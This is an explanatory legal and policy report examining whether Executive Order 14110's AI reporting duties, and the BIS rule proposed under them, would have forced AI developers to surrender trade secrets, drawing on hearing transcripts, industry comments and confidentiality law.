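# The claim that Executive Order 14110's reporting rules would force AI companies to surrender trade secrets

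## The reporting duty and who said it would expose trade secrets

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the federal government on their training plans, their security and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws or dangerous abilities in a system. Republican members of Congress and allied critics said this duty would force AI companies to surrender their trade secrets. The reports would have contained commercially sensitive information, but neither the order nor the rule Commerce later proposed under it named source code, training data or the model weights themselves (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run it) among the things companies had to report.

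### The order, the statute and the agency

The reporting duty took up a few paragraphs of an order more than 100 pages long. It applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general-purpose AI model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It also applied to anyone who owned a very large computing cluster.

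The order (Federal Register, 2023) cites the Defense Production Act (DPA) as its legal basis. Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct and survey industry in support of national defense. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies and restricts what it may then release. The critics' main legal objection concerned whether the law covers AI safety testing.

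Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), better known for export controls, handled the reporting. BIS also surveys companies in industries important to defense about their finances, suppliers, research spending and other matters, and it planned to collect the AI reports through that program. In September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds (Federal Register, 2024).

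| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order and gives Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS issues a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS proposes a rule that would make the reporting quarterly, with comments due by 11 October |
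| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order on the first day of his new term |

BIS did collect information through the January 2024 survey, but the quarterly system never took effect. In December 2024, Inside Global Tech's *U.S. AI Policy Expectations in the Trump Administration* (2024) still listed the rule among pending measures that the incoming administration would probably halt. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 a month later in an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). The revocation immediately stopped the developer requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Trump's June 2026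 AI order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

### What a trade secret is, and what it means to surrender one

"Trade secret" is a legal term, and federal law defines it in 18 U.S.C. 1839(3). Under the text in the U.S. Code (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, including plans, methods, processes and computer code. What matters is how the owner treats the information and why it is worth something. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, an instruction that judges can read to juries, breaks the definition into elements:

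- The information is actually secret, meaning that others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

Some of the information the order covered could meet this test. A company's plan to start a very large training run in the spring could qualify if nobody outside the firm has been told, since a competitor would like to know about it and the company has presumably taken care to keep it secret. A detailed account of how the company guards its model weights might qualify too. Red-team results are harder to classify in general. Results a developer has already published are no longer secret and fail the first element, while unpublished results that reveal how the developer tests and repairs its models might pass.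 Calling a report "sensitive" does not settle whether it contains trade secrets, because that depends on the particular fact and how the company has handled it.

The word "surrender" is even looser. It can mean that a company tells the government something in confidence, that the information is published and competitors read it, or that the company loses its legal protection and can no longer sue anyone who has taken or used the secret.

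Answering a confidential government survey does not by itself make a company's information "generally known", so the information can remain a trade secret under the statutory definition. Publication is far more damaging because it removes the secrecy on which both the commercial value and the legal protection depend. Section 4.2(a) required companies to give the government information they might have preferred to keep to themselves, but it contained no instruction to publish it, and BIS proposed to treat the answers as confidential. A critic who says that companies would have had to "surrender" secrets is therefore right if the word means disclosure to an agency. If it means more than that, the critic also has to show that the information would have got out, which was a separate argument about leaks and hacking.

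### Nancy Mace's hearing

The argument about trade secrets recurs in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the transcript of a subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024. Representative Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, said in her opening statement that the order made AI developers regularly hand over "highly sensitive proprietary data, like testing results", to the Commerce Department. She warned that having to share critical data about their most valuable assets could scare away new developers or send them abroad.

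She used stronger language when she questioned the witnesses. She said the order required firms to share with Commerce "on a daily basis the crown jewel secrets of the most powerful AI systems", and later spoke of reports about companies' "most sensitive business secrets". She also said the public worried about what the government would do with "testing information, algorithms, code and programming product".

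Parts of this go beyond the order. Section 4.2(a) required information "on an ongoing basis", which is vague, but it set no daily schedule, and the rule that BIS proposed six months after the hearing would have made the reports quarterly. The section also did not mention algorithms or code. The order did require test results, so Mace's first description, of proprietary data such as testing results, is close to the text. "Crown jewel secrets" is harder to defend. Most people would take an AI company's crown jewels to be its weights and the methods used to train them, but the order required companies to report who owned and held the weights and how the company protected them.

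Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors light regulation, made the case more carefully. He told the subcommittee that Section 4.2 would produce only a flow of "highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information" from companies to the government. That fairly describes reports on planned training runs and security measures. Chilson also conceded that the order gave only general categories and little detail about what companies would have to provide. His statement that the government was "asking for quite a lot", including sensitive information, was second-hand.

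Nobody at the hearing seems to have known much about what BIS was doing. When Mace asked whether the DPA provisions had led to any action, Chilson replied that he had heard of a request to some companies in mid-December. BIS dates its mandatory survey to 26 January, eight weeks before the hearing, but no one there described it. Chilson may have been thinking of some earlier contact, or he may have had the date wrong. Either way, the critics were working mostly from the wording of the order.

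The witnesses also raised other concerns. Mace asked what the risks would be if companies gave their test data to the government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, mentioned security risks and then "speech meddling", meaning officials pressuring companies over what their systems say. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute spoke about speech and about innovators having to seek permission. Chilson worried that people would be afraid to use AI tools to say things the government might dislike. None of the three said that a competitor would obtain a company's methods, the harm that trade-secret law exists to prevent. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, disagreed with them. She thought that developers should hand over their test results, "especially in high stakes", and that Commerce could keep the data safe.

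All four witnesses at the hearing came from think tanks or advocacy groups, so no AI developer testified about which of its trade secrets the reports would have revealed.

Mace also cited criticism from the attorneys general of 20 states, who had written to the Commerce Secretary the month before. Their letter was mainly about legal authority. The passage Thierer quoted from it complained of an "opaque and undemocratic process" in which developers would submit information for review behind closed doors. The attorneys general were objecting that the public would see too little of the process, which is close to the opposite of a fear of exposing trade secrets.

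### How "business secrets" became "trade secrets"

The words "trade secret" come from press summaries of the critics' position and do not appear in the printed transcript. Eric Geller in Wired in October 2024 and TechCrunch in January 2025, the month the order was revoked, both summarized that position as an argument about trade secrets.

In everyday English, "trade secrets" is a reasonable paraphrase of "most sensitive business secrets", but it makes the claim more specific than the one Mace put to the subcommittee. It implies that the information would meet a legal test that nobody at the hearing tried to apply. The paraphrase also tends to leave out who would receive the information. Mace was talking about disclosure to the Commerce Department, and she treated the risk that a foreign adversary would then steal the data as a further problem. A reader told only that companies had to disclose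 trade secrets could easily think the companies had to make them public.

Neowin's *President Trump revokes Biden's dangerous 2023 executive order addressing AI risks* quotes the Republican pledge to repeal an order that "hinders AI innovation" and imposes "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology's development. Republicans did not give trade secrets as the ground for repeal, though other critics may have used the legal term elsewhere.

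### NetChoice

NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, was among the order's first industry opponents, but the trade-secret claim should not be attributed to it. On the day Biden signed the order, its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" and an excuse to expand the president's power over the economy in a statement titled *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. He predicted that the order would keep new competitors out of the market and leave AI investment at the mercy of bureaucrats. He did not mention trade secrets or any other confidential information. Neowin likewise described the group as objecting to unnecessary burdens and stifled innovation.

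In comments to the Commerce Department on 22 April 2024 about a different rule, NetChoice (2024) warned that "the reporting could itself create security risks". Section 4.2(c) of the order required Commerce to propose regulations under which American cloud-computing providers would have to verify who their foreign customers were and report when one used their services to train a large AI model. This reporting duty rested on the president's emergency economic powers rather than the DPA, and the reports would have covered customers, not the provider's own models.

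The two duties are easy to confuse because they are next to each other in the same section of the order, the same department was responsible for both, and both initially used the same computing-power threshold to determine which models they covered. Even so, NetChoice's remark about security is one sentence in a passage about the cost of identity checks, and the comments do not develop it. The only "secrets" they mention belong to the federal government, which NetChoice thought was endangering them by relying too heavily on Microsoft. No NetChoice comment on the September 2024 proposal, docket BIS-2024-0047, has been found.

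### What other industry groups told BIS

Several groups commented on that proposal, and their filings are the closest thing in the public record to the views of the companies that would have had to report. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked for safeguards to protect "proprietary information with potential security implications". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that the reports would contain "highly sensitive information". The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has nearly 400 member companies, urged BIS in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) to put confidentiality first and to collect only what national defense required. BIS's own notice also described the information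 as "extremely sensitive" and invited suggestions on how to collect and store it.

The three industry associations shared Mace's view that the information was valuable and needed protection, but none of them asked BIS to drop the reporting duty or wrote that the rule would make companies give up trade secrets. Their first complaint was about workload. BIS had estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, and all three associations thought this was too low. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted them once a year.

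The filings do not prove that the companies were content, because a trade association commenting on a draft rule has good reason to be polite and to concentrate on details it can change. Still, an association that expected its members to lose their most valuable secrets would have had strong reason to say so in its filing.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that often criticizes technology regulation, did not raise secrecy. It thought collecting the data would help the government understand American AI capabilities and their weak points. It objected that computing power is a poor measure of risk and that the rule fitted open-source projects badly, because it is often unclear who owns or possesses a model that many people built together.

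## What companies would have had to report

Section 4.2(a) listed the subjects companies had to report on and let the Commerce Department decide how much detail to require on each. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to provide "information, reports, or records", without setting a length or format. A company could have covered most of these subjects in a few sentences or in a long technical file with internal documents attached. Whether its answers contained trade secrets would have depended largely on which of these the department wanted.

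### Which companies the duty covered

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model depends partly on what the model can do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Developers often cannot know this before training the model. The order therefore used computing power as the test until Commerce set its own technical conditions. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The duty also covered computing clusters whose machines stood in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second when training AI.

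BIS's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) kept the 10^26 threshold for training runs and left the biological models to a separate survey. It raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 Gbit/s, which would have excluded some slower ones. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data center, which could have brought in clusters spread over several sites.

According to BIS, the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" in September 2024, which explains why the low end of its estimate of companies over the thresholds was zero. The high end was 15. The reporting duty would have applied mostly to models that did not exist yet. At the March 2024 hearing, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's transcript, Chilson suggested that a company might keep its models small to stay under the threshold. That would be a large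 sacrifice to avoid reporting, though a company that really expected to lose its methods might accept it.

### Training plans

Developers had to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training, developing or producing a dual-use foundation model. They also had to describe how they protected training against sophisticated attacks, such as tampering with the data.

In a minimal answer, a company might tell BIS that it would start one training run above the threshold in June, at a named site, and that only approved staff could access the training systems. Even the date could be a trade secret if the company had not announced it. A detailed answer might give the number and type of chips, the planned size of the model, the sources of its data and the methods the company meant to use. Much of that would probably qualify as trade secrets, since a rival that knew the methods, for example,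 could skip months of costly experiments.

BIS's explanation of its rule partly supports the detailed version. The agency wrote that the government needed to know about the "characteristics" of models under development, and about how companies were "training those models to respond to different kinds of inputs". A company might have answered such a question in general terms, for instance by reporting that it used human feedback to teach its model to refuse dangerous requests. Still, this passage comes closer to training methods than anything in the order, and it is probably the best textual support for the critics' claim. BIS published it six months after the hearing, so nobody could have cited it there.

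### Model weights

The order required companies to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. It did not require companies to send BIS the weights themselves.

A company might answer only that it owned the weights, kept all copies encrypted on its own servers and limited access to a small group of employees. Little of this would be secret at most firms. A detailed answer could list the location of every copy, any outside companies that hosted copies, how staff got access and the weaknesses the company's own security tests had found.

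The identity of a hosting partner could be a trade secret if the contract was confidential. The security details could probably qualify as well, though they would be more useful to a thief than to a competitor. They are also the part of the reports that, if leaked, might lead to the theft of the model weights. The critics' "crown jewel" language therefore has some basis here, even though the order never required companies to hand over the weights.

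### Red-team results

The order's treatment of test results had two stages. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within Commerce, to write guidelines for red-team testing within 270 days, which ran out in late July 2024. After that, companies were to report how their models performed in relevant tests based on the NIST guidance. Until the guidance existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had conducted in four areas:

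- whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could copy or spread itself

In both stages, the company also had to describe the safety measures connected with the tests. The interim wording covered tests "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested for self-copying had no results to report.

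A company might report only the name of each test, the result and a brief description of the fix. For example, it might say that the model gave no more help with biological weapons than a search engine, but that the company still added a filter. A fuller report might include the testers' prompts, the success rate of each attack and the design of the filter. It would be more likely to contain trade secrets. It could also be dangerous, because people who want to misuse the model could use the prompts that defeat its safeguards.

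### Computing clusters

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This is the narrowest item in Section 4.2(a). A minimal answer would fit on one line, though a company might also include the chip types, network layout and expansion schedule.

Large data centers are hard to hide, so the existence and location of a cluster will often be public already. Its exact capacity may not be, and a cloud company's plans for the next six months could reveal how much demand it expects from customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) pointed to this indirectly when it listed the teams that would have to help prepare a report, which included engineers, testers, lawyers and the business teams that forecast customers' computing needs.

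### One reporting cycle

The order left the reporting schedule open. Under the proposed rule, companies would have emailed BIS a notice four times a year, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notice would have covered the past quarter and the following six months. Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024), a law firm's summary, adds that companies would have had to give the location of the activities. Another law firm, Steptoe (2024), thought the notice could be "fairly general", because BIS would collect the details afterwards through written questions.

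The company would have had 30 calendar days to answer those questions. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to send a new version, and BIS could have kept sending it back until it was complete. The company would have had seven days to respond to questions meant only to clarify an answer, and could have asked BIS to extend that deadline.

Take a company that decides in February 2025 to buy a cluster exactly at the threshold speed and train a model on it, and suppose that the proposed rule is in force. Clusters do not run at their theoretical maximum, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. If this one manages 40%, the time it needs to reach the training threshold is:

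10^26 operations ÷ (0.4 × 10^20 operations per second) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

In about a month, a computing cluster just large enough to fall under the reporting rules could train a model that also had to be reported. The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, which the same cluster could reach in about 42 minutes.

The rule set no deadlines for BIS, so its dates in this timetable are assumptions.

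| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April | The company notifies BIS that it plans to acquire the cluster and carry out the training run |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | The company's answers are due |
| 1 June | The training run begins |
| 10 June | BIS returns one answer as incomplete |
| 24 June | The corrected answer is due |
| 30 June | The run passes 10^26 operations |
| 1 July | BIS asks for a clarification |
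| 8 July | The clarification is due |
| 15 July | The company's next notice covers the new cluster, the finished run and its plans up to mid-January |

The company's first set of answers would describe its training plans and security. They would not include red-team results for the new model, because that item covered models a company had already developed. The company would report those results in the summer. The training run would also reach the threshold before BIS had finished asking about it, and BIS could not have stopped the run. Steptoe noted that the rule would have let BIS collect information but not order a company to take any particular safety measure.

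If the company then did nothing else above the thresholds, it would send BIS a short confirmation every quarter for seven quarters, from October 2025 to April 2027. It is less clear whether the company would have to keep describing the cluster during that time. The rule applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which does not obviously include continuing to own one. The Chamber asked BIS to clarify this. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) proposed that a company with nothing new to report should only have to confirm that the cluster was still running. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions.

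### The hearing's descriptions compared with the text

Several descriptions of the duty at the March 2024 hearing differ from the wording of the order and from the rule that followed.

| At the hearing | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mace: firms must share secrets "on a daily basis" | Reports "on an ongoing basis", with no schedule | Quarterly notices, then answers to BIS's questions |
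| Mace: developers must notify the government if they are "even considering" new AI systems | Companies developing a dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one | Training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including those planned within six months |
| Huddleston: developers must "submit to government-run red teaming" | Companies report the results of red-team tests; no duty to submit a model to government testers | The same |
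| Mace: the government would hold "testing information, algorithms, code" | Test results are on the list; algorithms and code are not | The same list, but BIS may ask about other topics |

Huddleston's description is the furthest from the order's text. She may have been thinking of a neighboring section, 4.1, which directed the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating AI models and NIST to help make testing environments available to developers. Neither instruction required a company to give its model to government testers.

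Mace was right that the reporting duty could apply to a company before it had a model to report on. Under the proposed rule, a company with a firm plan to start a qualifying training run in five months would have had to give notice. But "even considering" is an exaggeration. A company that has only discussed an idea has not shown that it intends to carry it out, and the order covered only very large models, not new AI systems in general.

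### Where the rule was broader than the order

BIS could have asked about topics beyond those listed in the rule. Its questions "must address, but may not be limited to" the listed topics, so a company could not have ruled out a question about its code or training data just by reading the rule.

BIS also added a requirement to report "other information" about how safe and reliable the models were, or about anything a company was doing that might threaten national security. The rule's introduction presented this as one of four things that Section 4.2(a)(i) required companies to report, but the order's text has only three, and BIS referred to "obligations 1–3" in the next paragraph. The fourth item may have begun as a drafting slip in the introduction, but it also appeared in the text of the regulation, where it would have had legal force.

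The rule repeated the order's wording on red-team results but left out the phrase "based on guidance developed by NIST". Under the order, NIST's guidelines would eventually have determined which tests companies had to report. The rule would instead have required companies to report performance in "relevant" tests, with no outside standard for what was relevant. BIS also wanted results from reliability tests, a broader category than the four dangers in the order's interim list.

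Supporters of the rule liked this flexibility. Encode, an AI advocacy group, argued that the standards would not go out of date because BIS could change both the questions and the technical conditions. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked BIS to go further and require an up-to-date overview of each company's safety and security practices, as well as a report within a week whenever a model behaved in an unforeseen way. CCIA instead asked BIS to draw up its standard questionnaire through an open consultation, so that companies would know in advance what it would ask.

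The open wording partly supports the critics, because BIS could have used it to ask for more than the order listed, provided that the Defense Production Act allowed it. But the wording is not evidence that BIS intended to ask for algorithms or code, and the agency's explanation of the rule mentions neither.

### The January 2024 survey

The questions BIS had already sent out on 26 January 2024 would be the best evidence of what it wanted, but BIS does not appear to have published them.

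Public descriptions of the survey were vague from the start. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to compel reports on powerful models and large clusters. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* could identify this survey as the apparent subject of that announcement only after the proposed rule came out. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that Commerce had received initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power.

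Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about the survey at a Stanford event in January. According to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), companies would have to report their computing power, their safety tests and "information on the ownership of data being fed to the model". The order's reporting requirements do not include data ownership. The phrase may be a garbled reference to the ownership of model weights, or the survey may have asked about data.

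A 2025 paperwork filing from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the agency's recent surveys but does not describe its questions. According to the filing, companies usually answer BIS surveys in a spreadsheet, mostly by ticking boxes and choosing from menus, with few open-ended questions. BIS estimates that one survey takes a company 11 hours on average.

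BIS estimated that reporting under the AI rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 83 hours per company each quarter if 15 companies reported, and more if fewer did. The agency evidently expected much fuller answers than its ordinary surveys produce, so one-line reports seem unlikely.

The most specific clues come from SIIA (2024), whose comments on the proposed rule discuss the survey's contents as if some of its members had filled it in. SIIA asked BIS to allow more open-ended, explanatory responses, which suggests that the AI survey also relied on fixed choices. Its comments indicate that the questions covered:

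- scores on a set of benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's general performance
- evaluations of dangerous capabilities
- whether a company would "pause" development or deployment
- the part that outside evaluators played in decisions to release a model

SIIA complained that these questions did not fit the companies' work well. It argued, for example, that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release. It also warned that benchmarks are imperfect measures that developers can game. It did not mention any request for code, algorithms, training data or weights, though it was suggesting improvements and did not need to address every question.

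The benchmark scores go beyond the order's explicit list, which covered red-team results but not general performance. They could also be trade secrets until the company published them, normally at the model's launch, because a rival could learn from them how good the next model would be.

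## Whether the information would have stayed secret

Once a company had answered BIS's questions, the government could have released its secrets, or someone could have stolen them. Several laws restricted release but did much less to protect against theft, the danger Mace stressed.

### Section 705(d) and the BIS regulations

BIS collected its information under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Subsection (d) protects information if the president deems it confidential or if the company supplying it asks for confidential treatment. The government may then publish or disclose it only if the president finds that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

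A company could therefore get protection by asking for it, without having to prove that information such as a training date or a benchmark score met the legal definition of a trade secret.

The exception in subsection (d) does not require the president to warn the company, hear its objections or limit who sees the information. If a red-team report showed that a widely used model could help attackers break into the control systems of power stations, the president might decide that the companies running those stations had to know. A general wish to inform the public about AI would not be enough to justify disclosure.

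Under 15 CFR 702.3, in the *Industrial Base Surveys* regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency deems every answer to its surveys confidential, whether or not the company asks. The regulations also give the president's power to make exceptions to the under secretary for industry and security, who runs BIS. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2015) that an executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Secretary, who passed it to the under secretary. The head of the agency that collected the reports could therefore also have decided to release them.

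BIS wrote in the Federal Register in September 2024 that these confidentiality protections would apply to everything companies submitted under the proposed AI rule. That promise appears in BIS's explanation of the rule but not in the text of the new regulation. The omission might have mattered for the quarterly notices, because section 702.3 covers answers to surveys, and a company would have sent its notice before BIS had asked it anything. A company could have avoided this problem by requesting confidential treatment in every notice.

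The criminal penalty covers only willful violations, so it would not have applied to an official who sent a report to the wrong address by mistake. BIS also said in 2015 that it was using "confidential" in the DPA's sense, not in the sense of national-security classification, so the rules for storing classified documents would not have applied automatically.

Section 705(d) also does not say whether giving a report to another agency counts as disclosing it. Until 1992, it had a second paragraph that barred disclosure of a Korean War price-control office's records "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with a few exceptions, but Congress deleted that paragraph. BIS often runs surveys at the request of other agencies, including the Defense Department and NASA. Each additional agency that received a copy of a report would have increased the risk of a leak.

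Under BIS's regulations, a nondisclosure agreement with a customer or supplier does not excuse a company from answering a survey. A developer's report might therefore have included the secrets of a chip supplier or a hosting partner.

### The Trade Secrets Act and public-records requests

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal business information they learn in their jobs, including trade secrets and details of a company's "processes, operations, style of work". An offender must lose the job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The act does not use the word "willfully", but it punishes only disclosures "not authorized by law", so it would probably not have applied if the under secretary had properly used the national-defense exception.

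Journalists, campaigners and competitors can all request government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The law's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold confidential business information, and the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use in a 2019 case about a request for data on food-stamp spending at individual grocery stores. According to the Justice Department's summary of the decision, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that commercial or financial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court rejected an older test that also asked whether release would cause "substantial competitive harm".

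Most of the AI reports would have met the new standard easily. A developer that kept its training plans private and sent them to BIS under 702.3 would have satisfied both conditions. Red-team results are a little less certain, because a requester could argue that safety test results are not commercial information. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, wanted to keep requiring genuine harm to the owner's business and thought that embarrassment should not count. Under his approach, the government might have had to release some unflattering test results.

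### What Monsanto lost and kept

In 1984, the Supreme Court considered a pesticide case about trade secrets held by the government. Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to give test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. Congress then allowed the EPA to use one company's data when considering a rival's application, and to disclose much of the safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

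In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret that state law treats as property. The owner's right depends on keeping others out, so an owner who reveals the secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses that right. An agency bound by Section 705(d) has such a duty, so a company would not have lost its rights in trade secrets it reported to BIS.

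Whether later disclosure would be a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data.

| Date of submission | The law at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | The pesticide law made no promise about safety data, and the Trade Secrets Act was not a guarantee | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the EPA had to keep trade secrets confidential | Yes, if the data were trade secrets and Monsanto was not adequately compensated |
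| After 30 September 1978 | The law openly allowed the EPA to disclose much of the data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms |

The AI reports most resemble the data Monsanto submitted from 1972 to 1978, because the government explicitly promised confidentiality in Section 705(d) and 702.3. If BIS had published a developer's training methods, the developer would have had a strong claim for compensation. If the under secretary had first made a national-defense finding, the government could have replied that the exception was in the law all along, like the terms Monsanto accepted after 1978. But the Court stressed that Monsanto had submitted its data voluntarily in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. AI developers had to report and received no license in return, so a court might have been more sympathetic to them.

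Even a company that won its case could not have made the information secret again once competitors had read it. The Court held that Monsanto could seek money, and that the lower court should not have blocked the EPA from using the new law. The prospect of a large bill does give officials a reason to be careful.

### Mace and the hacked email account

None of this would have deterred a foreign intelligence service. At the March 2024 hearing, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's transcript, Mace said that the Commerce Department had failed to stop hackers from breaking into Secretary Raimondo's email the year before. She asked the witnesses whether they trusted the department to keep AI companies' data from China or another foreign adversary. Thierer said no, and Chilson said "No, and we should not have to." Huddleston said only that cybersecurity needed more discussion,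 in government and beyond. Turner Lee said yes. Mace had asked for one-word answers, and nobody discussed how BIS would store the data.

The hack is a fair reason to worry, but it is weak evidence that the reports would have leaked. Intruders who can read the secretary's email cannot necessarily get into a separate BIS system, and Mace did not say that the hackers had obtained any company's information.

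Her example is a stronger objection to the rule BIS proposed six months later, under which companies would email their quarterly notices. Someone who broke into that mailbox could have learned which companies were about to train very large models or acquire big computing clusters. The detailed answers might not have been there, since BIS planned to explain later how to submit them and usually runs its surveys on an electronic survey system. BIS had also asked the public for advice on storing the information, so it had evidently not decided how to do so.

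### Villasenor's "target list"

Mace also cited John Villasenor, a fellow at Brookings. She said the order would create what he called a "target list" for adversaries planning cyber espionage or an attack on American AI computing infrastructure. Villasenor's *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (Brookings, 2023) uses the phrase only for the database of computing clusters. He feared that an enemy would steal data on the clusters' locations and capacities and later use it to disable the clusters. That would be a serious security problem, but it has little to do with trade secrets.

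Villasenor's other warning is closer to the critics' claim. Companies had to describe how they protected their model weights, and he thought that reporting these measures would weaken them. He compared an AI company to a jewelry store, which is safer when thieves have to guess at its defenses. Hackers who stole a report could use it as a "roadmap" to the model, which state-sponsored spies would want for its economic value. A company could therefore lose its weights to hackers without ever giving them to the government.

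As evidence that governments protect data poorly, Villasenor cited the mid-2010s breach of the federal Office of Personnel Management, which exposed information on tens of millions of people, and a breach in Maine that affected about 1.3 million. BIS would have needed a far smaller database for at most 15 companies, and could have kept it on an isolated system. However, few databases that small would have been as attractive to a spy. Hackers could already look for the same information on the companies' own servers, but the reports would have put details from several companies in one place.

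Villasenor questioned whether the benefits of reporting justified the risk. If Commerce did require reports, he wanted it to assume that foreign states would steal the data and to accept "highly generalized" answers. But under an existing regulation, 15 CFR 702.4, BIS treats an answer as inadequate if it gives only aggregate information where the question asks for specifics. Companies could therefore have given general answers only if BIS had asked more general questions. Section 705 also lets the government inspect records on a company's premises, which could have reduced the number of copies in Washington, but the proposed rule did not suggest this.

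In Geller's Wired article, Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, rejected the fear for companies' intellectual property. The list of reportable items partly supports him, since a rival could not rebuild a model from a summary of its test results and a statement of who owned the weights. Villasenor's point about security details is harder to dismiss, because a thief could use those details to steal the model itself.

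The industry comments of October 2024 contain no sign that the answers to the January survey had leaked. SIIA (2024) mentioned "recent breaches affecting government-held information", but did not say that they included the AI reports. The other trade associations did not mention a leak either. Their members would have had good reason to complain about a leak if they knew of one, but they might not have known if a foreign intelligence service had secretly copied the answers.

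### What the industry wanted BIS to change

SIIA gave the most detailed advice on storage. It warned BIS against relying on email, even with encrypted attachments, because a company might send the password in a second email and an intruder in the inbox could read both. It recommended an isolated environment with tight access controls. As a possible model, it suggested the portal through which software companies send security statements to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

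CCIA asked BIS to set out its security protocols in the rule and to provide a safer channel than email. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked BIS, in a single sentence, to keep the reports confidential and secure. Both groups also wanted the reports exempt from FOIA requests, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be. The reports probably already qualified for exemption after the Argus Leader decision, but a sentence in the rule saying so would have made companies more confident.

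CCIA and SIIA also asked BIS for "data minimization", which means collecting no more than the purpose requires. This would have been the surest defense against theft, since hackers cannot steal data that BIS does not have. Less frequent reports might have helped for the same reason, although all three associations mainly cited the workload when asking for them. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* asked for neither stronger safeguards nor fewer reports. None of the four organizations said that companies would lose trade secrets.

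One proposal from outside the industry would have given companies less control over their information. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) recommended a confidential channel for workers at AI companies to give the government information vital to national defense. Employers presumably could not have checked these messages for trade secrets first.

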